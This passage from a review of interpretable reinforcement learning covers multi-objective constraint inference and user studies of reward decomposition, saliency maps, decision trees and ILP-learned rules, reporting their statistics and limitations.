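Demonstrators may also want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the limits that everyone shares from individual preferences. In their test, some agents cross a grid preferring grass and others preferring rock, and none may enter water. The method sees 20 routes without knowing which kind of agent produced each one. It alternates between three steps:

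- Estimate how likely each route is to come from each kind of agent.
- Fit a reward to each kind, giving more weight to the routes that probably belong to it.
- Forbid the unvisited cell whose removal makes all the routes most probable, and continue until the gain is too small.

On a 5 by 5 grid, the inferred constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. If each cell is counted as either forbidden or allowed, these errors correspond to less than one wrong cell out of 25 for the inferred constraints and about six and nine for the earlier methods.

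Separating the preferences seems to contribute little to this result. In another test over 50 sets of routes, the error was 0.023 with two kinds of agent and 0.027 with only one, a difference smaller than the spread between sets. The method also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because nobody had visited them. A person has to specify the number of kinds in advance. The method returns a list of cells rather than rules, so a reader still has to notice that the cells are water. A rule learner such as ILASP could do that if it had a predicate for water.

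Constraint inference can also use trees. Another chapter of Baert's dissertation fits a tree to the demonstrations alone, so that its leaves enclose the demonstrated states in boxes, and treats everything outside the boxes as forbidden. This method suits continuous quantities such as speed and distance.

### Testing explanations on people

A readable form helps only if people can use it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* with 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each map. At 14 points in the game, participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did.

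One group got no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. The reward bars split the agent's value for each action into six parts, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none ($p = 0.005$). On their own, the reward bars had a clear effect ($p = 0.012$) and the saliency maps a weaker one ($p = 0.086$). Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for hitting friendly units even when it attacked enemies. These predictions were left over from random moves during training.

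Being able to describe an agent well does not guarantee being able to predict its choices. Prediction accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved over time. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than guessing. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while those with none used simple rules of thumb, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy.

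*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports user studies in two other environments. Reward decomposition substantially improved people's judgements of what an agent preferred, whereas saliency maps had added little in an earlier study. This is encouraging for explaining what an agent is trying to achieve, but the bars show values the agent itself learned. An inferred reward is a guess from outside the agent, and people might trust it just as much when it is wrong.

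In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva and colleagues asked 15 participants to work out the action for five states with each of three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, an ordered list of rules, and a small network that is linear because it has no activation functions. Participants rated the tree and the list as clearer and more usable than the network ($p < 0.0001$ for each) and finished faster with them. The network's weights had been simplified to make the arithmetic easier, and participants who later saw the full version said they would have given up. The comparison covers only ratings and times, so it doesn't show which form leads to the fewest mistakes.

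Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace a single tree for Ms. Pac-Man through four states and then rate their trust in it. The study did not compare the tree with any other form of explanation. The tree's tests also used unnamed outputs of a neural network, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so a participant could trace it correctly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

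The best evidence on logical rules comes from people learning a game rather than predicting an agent. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, since most people already play the original well. An ILP system had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The main comparison covered 58 people with middling scores on a first test. Half practised with explanations based on the rules, in words and pictures, and the other half practised without explanations.

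The explanations helped with positions that a player can win in two moves ($p = 0.028$). The rule for these is short and tells the player to make a move that gives them two open pairs and their opponent none. The explanations made players worse at three-move wins ($p = 0.005$), where the rule requires them to make one pair, anticipate the reply that blocks it, and check that the two-move rule will then apply. Correct rules can therefore make people worse at a task if applying them takes too many steps. Explanations made no difference to one-move wins, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect.

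The evidence is thinnest for programs, formulas, weighted rules and inferred rewards, which none of these studies tested. Huang et al. and Lage et al. tested whether people could infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, but didn't show participants a reward that a machine had inferred. The clinicians who assessed INTERPOLE said which display they preferred, which doesn't show whether they could use it to predict a decision.

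*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* calls for controlled user studies to test which measures of readability track human understanding. For inferred rewards, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) offers a suitable task, in which participants watched an agent and then judged which of two parts of the reward it prioritized. Researchers could give one group an inferred reward to read, show another only the recordings, and compare both groups' answers with the reward the agent had demonstrably learned to pursue.
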